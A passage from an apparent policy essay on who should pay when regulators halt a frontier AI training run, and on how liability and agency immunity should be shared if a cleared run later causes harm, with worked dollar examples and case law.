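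Compensating developers only for unlawful halts encourages reviewers to record their reasons and stay within their powers. But a developer with $180 million to gain from a lawsuit would sue in doubtful cases and might withhold facts that could help the other side. Judges should assess a halt on the evidence available when it was ordered. Otherwise, every halt that turned out to be unnecessary would look unlawful.

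A fixed schedule avoids most of this argument and gives the government a reason to finish within a week, but it could overpay developers. If 80 percent of the cluster did equally valuable work during the halt, the loss would be $36 million, about half the payment. The schedule should therefore cover only idle accelerators, which would reduce the payment to $13.8 million.

The fund protects a start-up from a single ruinous bill. In this example, the fee is 3.3 percent of the run's cost, and a developer pays it whether or not its run is halted. Careful developers would subsidise careless ones, so the fund should not cover halts caused by a developer's own violations and should raise the fee after repeated problems. Developers would also have a shared interest in pressing reviewers to order fewer halts.

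None of these options covers lost sales, which are hard to measure. A sensible compromise would use the fund to compensate for lawful halts of safe runs and public money to compensate for unlawful halts. The money should not come from the reviewing body's own budget, because officials who feared a bill of $180 million might approve almost any run.

### If harm follows a cleared hold

Suppose instead that the approving body clears the hold, the run continues, and the model later causes $1 billion of damage. The developer will argue in its defence that a public authority approved the run. The US Supreme Court has treated this kind of defence in two ways. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its maker. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a claim over inadequate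 warnings. The main difference was that Congress had expressly restricted state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

Lawmakers would have to say how far clearance protects a developer from liability. If the protection were complete, a developer would only need to persuade the reviewers, and would have less reason to keep looking for faults the reviewers had missed. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. He would hold them responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, and divide responsibility according to fault.

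On that approach, clearance could be evidence of care, but it would not decide the case. It would carry no weight if the developer had hidden a test result, and little if the harm came from a later stage that the reviewers never approved. The licence should also require insurance, because the start-up with $160 million left after its run could pay for less than a sixth of the damage.

The reviewing body may have been careless too. American law usually protects federal agencies from lawsuits when officials exercise judgement, but not when they ignore a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without required test data, and the Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. By the same reasoning, a victim could sue if an inspector cleared the hold on day 29 without a test the licence required,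 but probably not if the inspector misjudged a borderline score.

Most international organisations have much broader protection. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because the UN has immunity. In 2019 the US Supreme Court narrowed the immunity of some other international organisations, mainly for commercial activities, but clearing a training run is a regulatory act and would probably still be protected.

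Governments have agreed to an alternative to full immunity in the Law of the Sea Convention, which makes the Seabed Authority liable for damage from wrongful acts in the exercise of its powers, taking into account the contractor's contribution. The contractor is liable for its own wrongful acts on the same terms. If a court applied this rule to the $1 billion and found the reviewing body 20 percent at fault, the body would owe $200 million and the developer $800 million. With full immunity, either the victims would go without the $200 million or the developer would have to cover it.

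Immunity also affects the decision to halt a run. If a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, a $180 million halt is worth it whenever the chance of danger is above 1.8 percent. But if the body must pay for every halt of a safe run and has immunity for careless clearances, halting at a 10 percent chance of danger would cost it $162 million on average, while clearing the run would cost it nothing. A law that compensates developers for wrongful halts should therefore also compensate victims of careless clearances.
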